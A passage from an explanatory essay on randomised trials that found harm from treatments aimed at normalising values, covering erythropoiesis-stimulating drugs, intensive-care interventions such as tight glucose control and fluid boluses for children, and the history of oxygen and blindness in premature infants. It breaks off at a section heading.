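TREAT was the largest of the four and the only one with a placebo. Deaths hardly differed between the two groups (hazard ratio 1.05, 0.92 to 1.21), but 101 patients on darbepoetin had a stroke, compared with 53 on placebo, or one additional stroke for about every 42 patients over two and a half years. Darbepoetin reduced the share of patients who needed a transfusion from 24.5 to 14.8 per cent.

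Pooling the deaths in the table gives a relative risk of 1.13 (confidence interval 1.02 to 1.24). A 2010 review of 27 trials, many of them smaller, found relative risks of 1.09 (0.99 to 1.20) for death and 1.51 (1.03 to 2.21) for stroke. Aiming for normal haemoglobin therefore causes strokes and probably a few more deaths, but the evidence about deaths in kidney patients is inconclusive.

### The level assigned and the level reached

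In the Normal Hematocrit trial, patients randomly assigned to the higher haematocrit target died more often, even though within each group patients with higher haematocrits died less often, which seemed to support the old theory.

Both findings can be true because a patient's haemoglobin depends on her health as well as on her treatment. Infection, inflammation and poor nutrition make the marrow respond badly to epoetin, and they also make patients more likely to die. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has 600 robust and 400 frail patients, and that only the robust ones can reach a high target:

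| | Lower target | Higher target |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 600 robust patients | 60 (10%) | 72 (12%) |
| Deaths among 400 frail patients | 160 (40%) | 192 (48%) |
| All deaths | 220 (22%) | 264 (26.4%) |

The higher target increases everyone's risk of death by a fifth. But in the higher-target group, 12 per cent of the patients who reached the target die, compared with 48 per cent of those who did not and 22 per cent of patients in the lower-target group. A doctor who looked only at the levels patients had reached would conclude that high haemoglobin saves lives.

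In the Coronary Drug Project, men who took most of their capsules were less likely to die, even when the capsules were placebo. Among men assigned to clofibrate, 15 per cent of those who took at least 80 per cent of their capsules died within five years, compared with 25 per cent of those who took fewer. The corresponding figures on placebo were 15 and 28 per cent, so the difference is not evidence that clofibrate worked. The same healthy-user bias affected the hormone studies. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* re-examines this problem with newer statistical methods. Only a comparison of the groups as randomised avoids this bias.

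### Cancer patients

Cancer specialists had an additional reason to raise haemoglobin. Radiotherapy works less well on tissue short of oxygen, so they expected that correcting anaemia would make tumours easier to destroy. In a German-led trial published in 2003, 351 patients with head and neck cancer received epoetin or placebo during radiotherapy. Epoetin raised haemoglobin, but the cancer came back or grew sooner than on placebo, and the death rate was 39 per cent higher (1.39, 1.05 to 1.84). In a trial of 939 women with advanced breast cancer, 70 per cent of those on epoetin were alive after a year, compared with 76 per cent on placebo.

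In 2009 Julia Bohlius and her colleagues pooled the individual records of 13,933 cancer patients from 53 trials. The drugs raised the death rate by 17 per cent during the trials' treatment phase (hazard ratio 1.17, 1.06 to 1.30) and by 6 per cent over all available follow-up (1.06, 1.00 to 1.12). In patients on chemotherapy, the main approved use, the hazard ratio during treatment was 1.10 (0.98 to 1.24), so harm was likely but not established.

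*Erythropoiesis-stimulating agents in oncology* found no significant increase in mortality in a pool of 60 trials (odds ratio 1.06, 0.97 to 1.15), but its estimate is almost the same as Bohlius's for the longer period. In an earlier review that the paper reports, the odds ratio for death was 1.01 (0.89 to 1.15) in patients whose haemoglobin was below 10 at the start and 1.27 (1.05 to 1.54) in those who began above 12. The drugs therefore seem most dangerous in patients with little anaemia to correct, although this pattern may reflect other differences between the trials, such as the type of cancer.

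### Why might the drugs kill?

Blood becomes thicker as red cells take up more of it, and may clot more easily. In the Normal Hematocrit trial, 39 per cent of patients with the higher target had a clot in the vessel used for dialysis, compared with 29 per cent of those with the lower target. *Epoetin Alfa* describes a Jehovah's Witness who refused transfusions and took the drug before heart bypass surgery. One of her grafts soon clotted, and tests found no inherited clotting disorder. Her doctors blamed epoetin, though a single case cannot exclude other causes. However, an observational study found that the few dialysis patients who have haemoglobin above 12 without taking any drug did not die more often than others, which is evidence against this explanation.

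The TREAT investigators could not attribute the extra strokes to blood pressure, haemoglobin or the dose of darbepoetin. Blood pressure was an obvious possible cause because epoetin can raise it.

High doses of the drug may also do harm themselves, regardless of the haemoglobin level they produce. In CHOIR, patients on high doses had more deaths and cardiovascular events, and the higher target no longer had a significant effect once researchers adjusted for dose. This suggests that dose matters, but doctors give the highest doses to patients who respond poorly to the drug, and those patients are already sicker. Their illness could therefore make high doses look dangerous, through the same confounding that made high haemoglobin look safe. A trial would have to assign patients to fixed doses at random to separate the effect of the dose from that of the illness.

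In cancer patients, the drugs might also help tumours grow. Some laboratories have reported erythropoietin receptors on tumour cells, but others have attributed those findings to unreliable antibody tests. In TREAT, among patients with a history of cancer, 14 of 188 on darbepoetin died of cancer, compared with 1 of 160 on placebo. The numbers are small, but the difference is large. Clotting probably explains some of the deaths in both kidney and cancer patients, and tumour growth may explain others, but the evidence does not show which contributes most.

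### Payment, labels and targets

American clinics had a financial reason to use high doses. In 1991 Medicare, the government insurance programme that covers most dialysis patients, began paying for epoetin by the unit instead of by the injection. After that, clinics that bought the drug at a discount earned more by giving more of it. Doses rose steeply, and by the mid-2000s Medicare was spending about $2 billion a year on epoetin for dialysis.

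After CHOIR and the cancer trials, the Food and Drug Administration added a boxed warning in 2007. In 2011 it dropped the target range of 10 to 12 from the labels and told doctors to give kidney patients the lowest dose that avoids transfusions. It also advised them to consider starting the drug only when haemoglobin is below 10, and to reduce or interrupt it when haemoglobin passes 11 in dialysis patients. That same year, Medicare began paying a single fee for each dialysis treatment, which turned epoetin from a source of income into a cost for clinics. Average haemoglobin in American dialysis patients fell from about 12 to below 11. The labels now exclude cancer patients whose chemotherapy is meant to cure them. KDIGO, an international kidney guideline group, advises keeping haemoglobin below 11.5 in most adults on these drugs.

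*Effects of Erythropoietin Payment Policy on Cardiovascular Outcomes of Peritoneal Dialysis Patients* found that after an insurer loosened its payment rules, doses rose and patients with diabetes had fewer strokes and admissions for heart failure. But it compared patients from before and after the change, and other parts of their care may have improved too. TREAT, which randomised patients with diabetes who were not on dialysis, found almost twice as many strokes on the drug. A modest increase from a very low level may well be safe, but the payment study is weak evidence for more generous treatment.

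Clofibrate raised mortality in healthy men with high cholesterol, and torcetrapib raised it in patients at high risk of heart disease. Dextrothyroxine probably raised mortality too. Niacin gave no survival benefit when added to a statin and caused other harm, while dalcetrapib did not work. Drugs that stimulate red-cell production raised mortality in cancer patients during treatment. In kidney disease, the harm from these drugs depends on the patient and the haemoglobin target. They reduce the need for transfusions in severely anaemic patients, but aiming for normal haemoglobin causes strokes, and its effect on total mortality is still disputed.

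## Randomised trials in intensive care

Doctors may check a patient's cholesterol once a year and a dialysis patient's haemoglobin once a month, but in intensive care, monitors show heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen continuously, and a drop of blood gives the glucose level within a minute. Laboratories set the normal range for each value by measuring healthy people. Staff can adjust a drip or ventilator and watch most of these values change. The sickest patients usually have the most abnormal values, so it is natural to think that correcting the values will help.

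Deaths are common in intensive care, so a trial there can detect harm with far fewer patients than a trial in healthy people would need. The table shows six treatments that trials have linked to additional deaths. The figures for adults come from Critical Care Reviews' *Critical Care Trials Reporting a Mortality Effect*, a register of trials that found a significant change in mortality. Those for children come from *Mortality after fluid bolus in African children with severe infection* (2011).

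| Treatment and trial | Deaths with treatment | Deaths in comparison group | Patients treated per additional death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised oxygen delivery, Hayes, 1994 | 27 of 50 (54%) | 17 of 50 (34%) | 5 |
| Growth hormone, Takala, 1999 (Finnish trial) | 39% | 20% | 5 |
| Growth hormone, Takala, 1999 (multinational trial) | 44% | 18% | 4 |
| Steroids for head injury, CRASH, 2004 | 1,052 of 4,985 (21.1%) | 893 of 4,979 (17.9%) | 32 |
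| Tight glucose control, NICE-SUGAR, 2009 | 829 of 3,010 (27.5%) | 751 of 3,012 (24.9%) | 38 |
| Fluid boluses for children, FEAST, 2011 | 221 of 2,097 (10.5%) | 76 of 1,044 (7.3%) | 31 |
| Starch solution, 6S, 2012 | 201 of 398 (51%) | 172 of 400 (43%) | 13 |

### Oxygen delivery, growth hormone and steroids

The amount of oxygen that reaches the tissues each minute is the heart's output multiplied by the oxygen in each litre of blood. A healthy adult at rest pumps about 5 litres of blood a minute, each carrying about 200 millilitres of oxygen, and uses a quarter of that oxygen. Doctors had noticed that patients who survived major surgery tended to have above-normal oxygen delivery, and inferred that very sick tissues need more oxygen than normal.

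A 1993 trial of 107 high-risk surgical patients seemed to confirm that raising oxygen delivery saved lives. Of the patients whose oxygen delivery was raised, 5.7 per cent died, compared with 22 per cent of the others (Kotani, Turi and colleagues, 2023, *Positive single-center randomized trials and subsequent multicenter randomized trials*). Michelle Hayes and her colleagues then tried the approach in 100 intensive care patients who had not reached the oxygen targets with fluid alone. Half received the inotrope dobutamine until their oxygen delivery was above normal. Their tissues took up no more oxygen, and their mortality was 20 percentage points higher than in the other half (confidence interval 0.9 to 39.1).

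Patients who survive surgery may have high oxygen delivery because their hearts are strong. If so, raising it with a drug would only strain a weak heart. The same confounding made high haemoglobin look protective in dialysis patients. The 1993 result may differ because those patients started treatment around the time of surgery, before their organs had failed. But both trials were small, and the investigators stopped Hayes's trial early, so neither is reliable.

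The evidence against growth hormone is much stronger. Patients who spend weeks in intensive care lose muscle, including the muscle they need to breathe without a ventilator. Growth hormone makes the body retain protein, and in small studies it had improved patients' nitrogen balance, a measure of whether they are gaining or losing protein. Takala and his colleagues ran two simultaneous trials with 532 patients in all. The hormone roughly doubled the risk of death in both, with relative risks of 1.9 (1.3 to 2.9) and 2.4 (1.6 to 3.5). Two such results are very unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear why more patients died on the hormone, though infections and organ failure accounted for much of the difference.

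Doctors had given steroids for head injuries for decades, because an injured brain swells inside a rigid skull and steroids reduce the swelling around brain tumours. The earlier trials were too small to show whether this saved lives. CRASH randomised 10,008 patients, half the planned number, before its investigators stopped the trial because more patients were dying with steroids than without (relative risk of death 1.18, 95% CI 1.09 to 1.27). They did not measure swelling, so nobody knows whether the steroids reduced it. A trial of Hayes's size could not have detected this effect, since only about 11 deaths would be expected with steroids and 9 without.

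### Tight glucose control: one hospital against forty-two

Severe illness makes the body resist insulin and release more glucose, so blood glucose rises even in patients without diabetes. Patients with higher glucose die more often. In 2001 Greet Van den Berghe and colleagues in Leuven, Belgium, reported that using insulin to keep glucose normal reduced mortality in their surgical intensive care unit from 8.0 to 4.6 per cent. Kotani and colleagues note that international sepsis guidelines recommended glucose control by 2004, though with a less strict target than the Leuven trial's.

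Some specialists doubted that the result would hold elsewhere, and larger trials seldom confirm single-centre reports of fewer deaths in intensive care. The Leuven group's second trial, in 1,200 medical patients, found no significant difference in mortality. *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand* reports that units there never adopted the treatment. Investigators from those countries and North America then ran NICE-SUGAR in 42 hospitals and found more deaths with tight glucose control (odds ratio 1.14, 1.02 to 1.28).

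The two trials differed in much more than size. The table's data come from the register and *Experimental and clinical evidences for glucose control in intensive care*. Where a cell has two figures, the one for tight control comes first.

| | Leuven, 2001 | NICE-SUGAR, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,548, mostly after heart surgery | 6,104, medical and surgical |
| Tight target (mg/dl) | 80–110 | 81–108 |
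| Comparison group | Insulin only above 215, aiming for 180–200 | 180 or below |
| Average morning glucose (mg/dl) | 104 and 155 | 118 and 145 |
| Glucose infused per day | Goal of 200–260 g | About 24 g |
| Severe hypoglycaemia | About 5% and 0.8% | 6.8% and 0.5% |
| Deaths | 4.6% and 8.0% (in intensive care) | 27.5% and 24.9% (at 90 days) |

The most important difference is probably feeding. Leuven's patients received large amounts of intravenous glucose from the first day, while NICE-SUGAR's patients received most of their food by tube. Insulin may have saved lives in Leuven by undoing the harm of the feeding. If so, the trial showed only that patients on a heavy glucose infusion need insulin, and doctors acted on a much broader conclusion.

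Accurate measurement also matters when the target is close to dangerously low glucose levels. Leuven's nurses tested arterial blood on an accurate analyser, whereas NICE-SUGAR's hospitals used whatever devices they had, including bedside meters. A meter that reads 20 per cent too high does no harm when a patient's glucose is 150, but when it is 70 the meter shows 84, which is within the tight target, so the nurse keeps the insulin running.

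Too much insulin causes low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can damage the brain and disturb the heart's rhythm. This probably explains only some of the additional deaths in NICE-SUGAR. Tight glucose control caused severe hypoglycaemia in an additional 6.3 per cent of patients and killed an additional 2.6 per cent. Severe hypoglycaemia could account for all of those deaths only if it killed two in five of the additional patients who had it. It was also nearly as common in the 2001 Leuven trial, where deaths fell.

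Van den Berghe's group tested tight control again in TGC-Fast, a trial of 9,230 patients published in 2023. None received early feeding by vein, and a computer program advised nurses on insulin doses, which made severe hypoglycaemia rare. After 90 days, 10.5 per cent of patients with tight control had died, compared with 10.1 per cent of those whose doctors tolerated blood glucose up to 215 mg/dL. The lack of benefit supports the explanation that tight control helped in the Leuven trial because patients there were fed early by vein. But the confidence interval for the relative risk runs from 0.92 to 1.17, which includes NICE-SUGAR's 1.10, so the trial doesn't show that tight control is safe.

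*Critical care nutrition and the legacy of Rinaldo Bellomo*, a tribute to one of the early sceptics of tight glucose control, credits NICE-SUGAR with saving millions of lives. The trial did change practice, but that number is hard to believe. At one extra death per 38 patients, saving even two million lives would require 76 million patients who would otherwise have had tight control.

### Fluid for children in shock

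In shock, too little blood reaches the tissues. A child in shock from a severe infection may have cold legs, a weak pulse and a racing heart. *Effects of saline or albumin fluid bolus in resuscitation* (Levin, Cunnington and colleagues, 2019) describes the theory that infection makes small blood vessels leak and larger ones widen, so less blood returns to the heart. A bolus, a large volume of fluid run quickly into a vein, should then refill the circulation. Doctors thought it worked because patients' pulses strengthened and their hands and feet warmed up.

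Maitland, George and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring mechanisms of excess mortality with early fluid resuscitation*, found that the international guideline for fluid resuscitation in children rested on two retrospective studies from one hospital, with 34 and 91 patients. Both studies included only children who had survived long enough to reach intensive care. Few doctors in Europe and North America would have agreed to withhold fluid boluses for a trial. But many African hospitals did not give them routinely, and some doctors there feared that rapid fluid would build up in the lungs or make the brain swell.

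This disagreement made the FEAST trial possible. Between 2009 and 2011, it enrolled 3,141 feverish children with signs of shock in Uganda, Kenya and Tanzania. Half were under two years old, and 57 per cent had malaria. The investigators randomly assigned them to a bolus of saline, a bolus of albumin (a blood protein in salt solution) or no bolus. A child weighing 10 kilograms would receive 200 to 400 millilitres in a bolus, while a child of the same weight in the no-bolus group would receive only maintenance fluid, at 40 millilitres an hour. All the children received antibiotics and any malaria treatment they needed. The trial excluded children with malnutrition or gastroenteritis, and the few with severely low blood pressure all received boluses.

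The investigators stopped recruiting early on the safety committee's advice. Within 48 hours, 10.6 per cent of the children given albumin and 10.5 per cent of those given saline had died, compared with 7.3 per cent of those given no bolus. The relative risk of death with any bolus was 1.45 (1.13 to 1.86), and the difference was still there after four weeks.

As doctors expected, boluses improved the signs of shock, which had disappeared after one hour in 43 per cent of the children who received a bolus and 32 per cent of those who did not. Children whose shock had resolved by then were also less likely to die, with a death rate of 4 per cent compared with 10 per cent among the rest. If boluses had only resolved shock in another 11 per cent of children, the overall death rate should have fallen by about 0.7 percentage points, but it rose by 3.3 points. A doctor at the bedside would have seen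 more children recover in the first hour and would have had no reason to suspect the fluid.

### What killed the children?

Maitland and colleagues, who ran the trial, expected the additional deaths to have come from fluid in the lungs or swelling of the brain. A committee classified each child's cause of death without knowing which children had received boluses. The clearest difference was in deaths from circulatory collapse, which killed 4.6 per cent of children given a bolus and 2.6 per cent of those not given one. Breathing failure killed 2.2 and 1.3 per cent respectively, and brain complications 2.1 and 1.8 per cent. Boluses given to treat shock therefore seem to have caused fatal shock later. In a commentary, *Causes of death after fluid bolus resuscitation*, Myburgh and Finfer (2013) suggested that the fluid had been toxic to the heart, or that blood returning suddenly to tissue that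 had been short of it had caused injury.

Levin and colleagues reached a different conclusion from the same data. They combined vital signs into scores for circulation, breathing and brain function. One hour after a bolus, circulation was slightly better on average, but breathing and brain function were slightly worse. Later blood tests showed diluted haemoglobin, more chloride and more acid. Saline and the albumin solution both contain much more chloride than blood, and the extra chloride makes blood more acidic. When the researchers adjusted for all these changes, the difference in deaths between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

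The model is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers had to estimate the children's blood chemistry at one hour because nobody had measured it, and they chose the scores and built the model knowing the trial's result. If chloride were a major cause of the deaths, fluids with less of it should save lives. In the BaSICS trial of 10,520 adults, 26.4 per cent of those given a lower-chloride fluid died, compared with 27.2 per cent of those given saline, a difference that chance could easily produce. Adults in intensive care are very different from these children, but the result gives the chloride theory little support.

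The harm in FEAST was similar in children with and without malaria, and with and without severe anaemia, so the trial's data do not support critics' argument that its result applied only to children with either condition. Levin and colleagues sorted the children into three groups by their condition on arrival. In the least sick group, 51 of 1,327 children given boluses died (4 per cent), compared with 6 of 658 not given them (1 per cent). In the group with the worst breathing and brain function, boluses made no clear difference.

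A more serious objection is that these hospitals had no ventilators. *Fluid therapy in critical illness* suggests that giving fluid rapidly creates a need for other support, which a well-equipped unit can provide. A trial in Zambia found a similar effect in 209 adults with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and low blood pressure, most of whom had HIV. Of those assigned to early fluid, with drugs to raise blood pressure and transfusions if needed, 48 per cent died, compared with 33 per cent of those given usual care. These patients also had almost no access to ventilators, so the trial does not show whether boluses are safe where intensive care is available. They may be, but after FEAST, the burden of proof is on those who recommend them.

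### Starch solutions

Salt water soon leaks out of the blood vessels, so doctors looked for fluids that would stay in. Hydroxyethyl starch has large molecules that hold water in the bloodstream, which should let a smaller volume restore the circulation. The 6S trial compared starch with a salt solution in 798 patients with severe sepsis and found a relative risk of death of 1.17 (1.01 to 1.36) with starch. An earlier German trial, VISEP, had found more kidney failure with starch, according to Asfar, Claessens and colleagues (2013) in *Residual rates of mortality in patients with severe sepsis*.

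The larger CHEST trial enrolled 7,000 patients who were less sick. Of those given starch, 18.0 per cent died, compared with 17.0 per cent of those given saline (relative risk 1.06, confidence interval 0.96 to 1.18), but more patients on starch needed dialysis or similar treatment. The two trials' results are compatible, because CHEST's confidence interval includes 6S's estimate. Ordinary salt solutions are cheap and do not damage the kidneys in this way, so doctors had little reason to keep using starch even if it did not raise mortality.

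### Harmful results in 2025 and 2026

Sevoflurane is an anaesthetic gas that doctors can use to sedate patients on ventilators. *Design and Rationale of the Sevoflurane for Sedation* reports that it improved oxygen levels and reduced inflammation in pilot studies of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure. An earlier trial in patients with COVID-19, *Sedation with Sevoflurane versus Propofol in COVID-19 Patients*, reported longer survival with sevoflurane and proposed it as a first choice.

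The SESAR trial, published in 2025, compared the inhaled sedative sevoflurane with injected propofol in 687 patients at 37 French units. After 90 days, 52.9 per cent of the sevoflurane group had died, against 44.3 per cent of the propofol group (hazard ratio 1.31, 1.05 to 1.62). *Sedative medications* objects that over half of the patients had COVID-19 and that the protocol required deeper sedation than doctors now recommend. Lighter sedation with sevoflurane may be safer, but the protocol applied to both groups, so these features do not explain the higher mortality on sevoflurane.

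Vitamin C seemed a promising treatment for severe burns because it neutralises harmful oxygen compounds and may protect the lining of blood vessels. In the VICTORY trial (2026), 18 of 120 patients on high doses died within 28 days, compared with 9 of 118 on placebo. The investigators report an adjusted relative risk of 1.96 with an interval from 1.32 to 2.90, which is surprisingly narrow for 27 deaths; the raw counts give an interval from 0.92 to 4.2. JAMA Network's *High-dose intravenous vitamin C and mortality and organ dysfunction* calls the treatment "possibly harmful", which seems right. An earlier trial of the same dose in 872 patients with sepsis also found that death or lasting organ failure was more common with the vitamin.

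### Are abnormal values a defence?

Maitland and colleagues suggest that shock may be an adaptive response. Narrowing the vessels in the skin and limbs could reserve blood for the heart and brain and keep a child alive on the way to hospital, so suddenly reversing it might kill her. High glucose may similarly fuel the brain and immune cells. If so, the normal range would be the wrong target for sick people.

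The argument that abnormal values are a useful defence is easy to make after a trial has found harm, and it does not fit all the cases. Hayes raised oxygen delivery above normal, and Takala gave patients very high doses of growth hormone, so neither trial tested a return to normal. Swelling inside a closed skull is unlikely to be a useful defence. These treatments could also have killed patients through side effects, whether or not the abnormal value was protective.

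FEAST allows a more direct test of the idea that removing a protective response can kill. If boluses killed in this way, the harm should have been concentrated in the children whose shock resolved. The relative risk of death was similar in those children (1.98, 0.94 to 4.17) and the others (1.67, 1.23 to 2.28). The test is imperfect, because the confidence intervals are wide and the boluses themselves affected which children recovered by one hour, but it does not support the idea. TGC-Fast does not support it either, since it lowered glucose with little hypoglycaemia and found no clear harm.

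Other trials in the register compared correcting a value with tolerating it:

- **Oxygen.** Among 16,500 adults on ventilators in UK-ROX, 35.4 per cent died with a lower oxygen target and 34.9 per cent with usual care.
- **Acidity.** Correcting severe acidity in patients with kidney injury left deaths almost unchanged, at 62.1 per cent against 61.7 per cent, though fewer patients needed dialysis.
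- **Haemoglobin.** In patients with severe stomach or gut bleeding, 5 per cent died when doctors waited for a lower haemoglobin before transfusing and 9 per cent when they transfused sooner. After heart surgery, one trial found more deaths with the lower threshold, but a larger trial did not.
- **Blood pressure.** In septic shock, nitric oxide widens the blood vessels. A drug that blocks its production increased deaths from 49 to 59 per cent.

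In most of these trials, correcting abnormal values made little difference to deaths, which suggests that such values are not generally protective. Even when tolerating an abnormal value saves lives, the value itself may not be the reason. In a trial of 861 patients, ventilating damaged lungs with smaller breaths reduced deaths from 39.8 to 31.0 per cent, even though it lets carbon dioxide build up. The usual explanation is that large breaths injure the lungs.

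The growth hormone results don't fit an evolutionary version of the argument, which predicts that interfering with the body's response does the most harm early in an illness. Natural selection could have shaped the response to the first hours of an infection, which some of our ancestors survived, but not to a third week on a ventilator. Growth hormone was given to patients with prolonged illness, and it caused the largest increase in deaths of the six treatments.

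So the adaptive argument has not been shown to predict which treatments are dangerous. There is better support for a more modest rule, that adults in intensive care often tolerate moderately abnormal values and that separate evidence is needed to show that correcting them helps. Even this rule may not apply to oxygen in premature babies.

In randomised trials, growth hormone raised mortality in patients with prolonged critical illness, steroids raised it in patients with head injury, and fluid boluses raised it in severely ill African children without access to intensive care. Starch raised mortality in patients with severe sepsis, but in less sick patients the trials established only that it damaged the kidneys. Sevoflurane raised mortality in patients with severe lung failure when given under the SESAR trial's protocol. The harm from raised oxygen delivery, tight glucose control and vitamin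 C depends on the patient or is disputed.

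## Oxygen for premature infants: harm, correction and overcorrection

Premature infants are much more sensitive to how much oxygen they receive than the adults in the UK-ROX trial seemed to be. In the 1940s, doctors gave premature infants so much oxygen that thousands went blind. Doctors then restricted oxygen to save infants' sight, and infants probably died as a result. Trials in this century have found that keeping infants' oxygen levels even in the lower half of the accepted range increases deaths.

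### Pink skin and regular breathing

A premature infant short of oxygen often turns blue, and extra oxygen turns the skin pink again. Doctors recommended oxygen for these blue spells from 1900. *Retrolental Fibroplasia*, a 1980 history by the paediatrician William Silverman, republished online by Neonatology on the Web, describes a Chicago nursery where survival rose from 68 to 79 per cent after an oxygen unit arrived. The staff partly credited the oxygen, but survival had already risen from 52 to 68 per cent before the unit existed, and fewer than half of the infants went into it.

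Two studies in 1942 led doctors to give oxygen to infants who seemed well. In Detroit, researchers found that 25 of 33 healthy premature infants breathed irregularly, stopping and starting. They put 28 of the infants in 70 per cent oxygen (ordinary air contains 21 per cent), and 23 began to breathe regularly. The researchers admitted they had no proof that regular breathing was better for the infants. The other study found that infants could have low blood oxygen without looking blue. Doctors suspected that this shortage caused the brain damage common in premature infants, so they began giving oxygen for weeks as a precaution. Incubators built after the war made high concentrations easy to maintain.

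Day (1980), in *Retrolental Fibroplasia*, describes the rationale for giving premature infants oxygen as reasonable. Most premature infants who died seemed to die of breathing problems, and young animals lived comfortably in pure oxygen, which their mothers could not tolerate for long. But regular breathing was only a surrogate marker, as were the oxygen readings that led doctors to nurse premature infants face down.

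### Blindness in the best nurseries

In 1942 the Boston eye specialist Theodore Terry described five premature infants with a greyish membrane behind the lens of the eye. He suspected "some new factor" was responsible, and by 1945 he had collected 117 cases. Doctors named the disease retrolental fibroplasia (scar tissue behind the lens) and now call it retinopathy of prematurity. By 1953 it had blinded about 10,000 children, 7,000 of them in the United States, though Silverman described the total in his notes as an educated guess.

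Reedy's *The discovery of retrolental fibroplasia and the role of oxygen* reports that the cases were concentrated in the most advanced American nurseries. That was a clue, but these nurseries differed from others in many ways, and doctors proposed more than 50 causes.

Doctors also tried to treat the disease. In *The Lesson of Retrolental Fibroplasia* (1977), Silverman recalls giving the hormone ACTH to 31 infants with early signs of it. Twenty-five went home with normal eyes. At another hospital that did not use the hormone, six of seven such infants went blind. Silverman and his colleagues then ran a randomised trial. About a third of the infants on ACTH went blind, compared with a fifth of the others, and more of the treated infants died. About three-quarters of early cases turned out to clear up without treatment.

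### Too much oxygen, then too little

In 1951 the Melbourne doctor Kate Campbell reported that 23 of 123 premature infants (19 per cent) developed the disease in a hospital that used oxygen freely, compared with 4 of 58 (7 per cent) in two hospitals that used less. The relative risk is 2.7, with a confidence interval from just under 1 to 7.5. In Birmingham, England, Mary Crosse saw the disease appear when the new National Health Service made oxygen affordable and disappear when she restricted its use, but her evidence came from only 19 infants.

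Other hospitals reported the opposite. In Paris, 6 per cent of 344 infants given continuous oxygen had scarred retinas, compared with 8 per cent of 135 given very little. In New Orleans, doctors traced 96 children who had each spent at least four weeks in oxygen that the staff estimated at 50 per cent, and none had the disease. But nobody had measured the concentration, and Day says the staff kept the incubators' louvres open, so much of the oxygen probably escaped.

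Some doctors thought the cause was a lack of oxygen, in which case the remedy would be more oxygen. The Illinois eye specialist Thaddeus Szewczyk saw damage appear when infants were moved suddenly from incubators to ordinary air, and lessen when he put them back.

Norman Ashton's experiments on kittens in London showed how both sides could be partly right. Blood vessels start growing into the human retina in about the fourth month of pregnancy, apparently because its inner layers need oxygen. In an infant born very early, they have not yet reached the retina's edges. High oxygen in the blood first narrows these immature vessels and then destroys them. While the infant remains in the incubator, the retina still gets enough oxygen from a neighbouring layer of the eye. Once the infant returns to ordinary air, that supply is no longer enough, and new vessels grow in a disorderly way, some of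 them out of the retina into the jelly that fills the eye. This growth usually subsides, but in a few infants the vessels bleed and form scars that pull the retina loose.

An infant's eyes could look normal for weeks after treatment, which had misled doctors. This delay also explains Szewczyk's observations, because the harmful growth begins when the oxygen stops.

### Trials of less oxygen

Arnall Patz, a young eye doctor at Gallinger Municipal Hospital in Washington, proposed the first controlled trial. Reviewers of his grant application feared he would "kill a lot of babies" to test a wild idea. He assigned infants alternately to high or low oxygen, which is weaker than random assignment because staff know which treatment the next infant will get. Some older nurses shared the reviewers' fear and secretly turned the oxygen on at night for infants in the low group.

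Severe disease developed in 7 of 28 infants on high oxygen and none of 37 on low oxygen. Chance alone would produce such a result about twice in a thousand trials, and the nurses' interference should have reduced the difference. The 1952 report did not give the number of deaths in each group, although the reviewers and nurses had worried about deaths.

In a randomised trial at Bellevue Hospital in New York, published in May 1954, 12 of 40 infants on low oxygen died, compared with 9 of 45 on high oxygen. The investigators attributed the difference to chance and concluded that restricting oxygen did not appear harmful. Day and his colleagues later calculated that a trial of this size had only a one-in-eight chance of detecting a true 50 per cent rise in deaths.

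The largest trial, the Cooperative Study, ran at 18 American hospitals from July 1953 to June 1954. According to Neonatology on the Web, a minority at the planning meeting thought the case against oxygen was already strong enough to make another trial immoral, while one group thought restricting oxygen would expose infants to an unjustified risk of death.

The planners tried to limit both risks. They enrolled infants who weighed 1.5 kilograms or less at birth and had survived for 48 hours. For the first three months, they randomly assigned one infant in three to routine oxygen, at more than 50 per cent for 28 days. The others received oxygen only if their condition required it, and at no more than 50 per cent. If death rates did not differ by then, every later infant would receive restricted oxygen.

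| | Routine oxygen | Restricted oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths by 40 days, random phase | 15 of 68 (22%) | 36 of 144 (25%) |
| Deaths by 40 days, later infants | No infants assigned | 115 of 574 (20%) |
| Scarred retinas, all infants examined | 12 of 53 (23%) | 35 of 533 (7%) |

Scarring was 3.4 times as common with routine oxygen (confidence interval 1.9 to 6.2). Most infants on restricted oxygen entered the study after the randomised phase, so this is not a purely randomised comparison. But the result agrees with Patz's trial and Ashton's experiments on kittens, and the epidemic ended soon after hospitals cut back on oxygen. Together, these findings leave little doubt that oxygen was the main cause of the epidemic.

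The evidence that restriction was safe was much weaker. In the randomized phase, the relative risk of death with restricted oxygen was 1.13 (confidence interval 0.67 to 1.92), so restriction might have nearly doubled deaths.

### The first two days

Requiring infants to survive for 48 hours before they entered the study made sense for studying blindness. Most deaths of premature infants occur in the first two days, and an infant who dies then cannot show whether oxygen harms the eyes. Nurses who opposed restricting oxygen were also more willing to cooperate if the restriction did not apply during those days.

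According to the notes on Neonatology on the Web, 634 other infants in the same weight range died in these hospitals before they were 48 hours old. Another 166 died after entering the study. The study's count therefore excluded nearly four-fifths of the deaths.

The rule hid early deaths. It also meant that the study never tested restriction at the age when infants most often die of oxygen shortage, because staff could give oxygen freely for the first 48 hours. Hospitals that later restricted oxygen from birth were using a different treatment from the one in the study.

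Even a small effect on early deaths would have mattered. About 45 per cent of infants of this weight died within 48 hours of birth. If restricting oxygen from birth had raised that to 50 per cent, 5 more of every 100 infants born would have died, while about 7 would have escaped scarred retinas, which sometimes cause only partial loss of sight.

Harry Gordon, whose own review of hospital records in Colorado had suggested that restriction was safe, pointed out the problem in a 1957 letter, but few doctors took notice.

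### The 40 per cent rule

In April 1954, before the results were available, New York City's health department sent hospitals a circular telling them to give premature infants oxygen only as needed and never above 40 per cent. The department left out an exception its advisory committee had made for infants who were struggling to breathe. State and city health departments across the country soon issued similar advice, and lawsuits by the families of blinded children gave doctors another reason to comply.

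The Cooperative Study had not found any oxygen concentration above that of ordinary air to be safe, including 40 per cent. The risk seemed to depend on how long an infant received oxygen, and the study's organiser, Everett Kinsey, wrote to object to the emphasis on concentration. His analysis was weak because nobody had randomly assigned infants to different concentrations.

A single ceiling of 40 per cent oxygen could not suit every infant, because damaged lungs pass less oxygen into the blood. The same concentration may be too much for a healthy infant and far too little for one with lung disease. In the early 1960s doctors became able to measure oxygen in small blood samples, and found that many infants with breathing trouble were short of oxygen at 40 per cent.

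### How many infants died?

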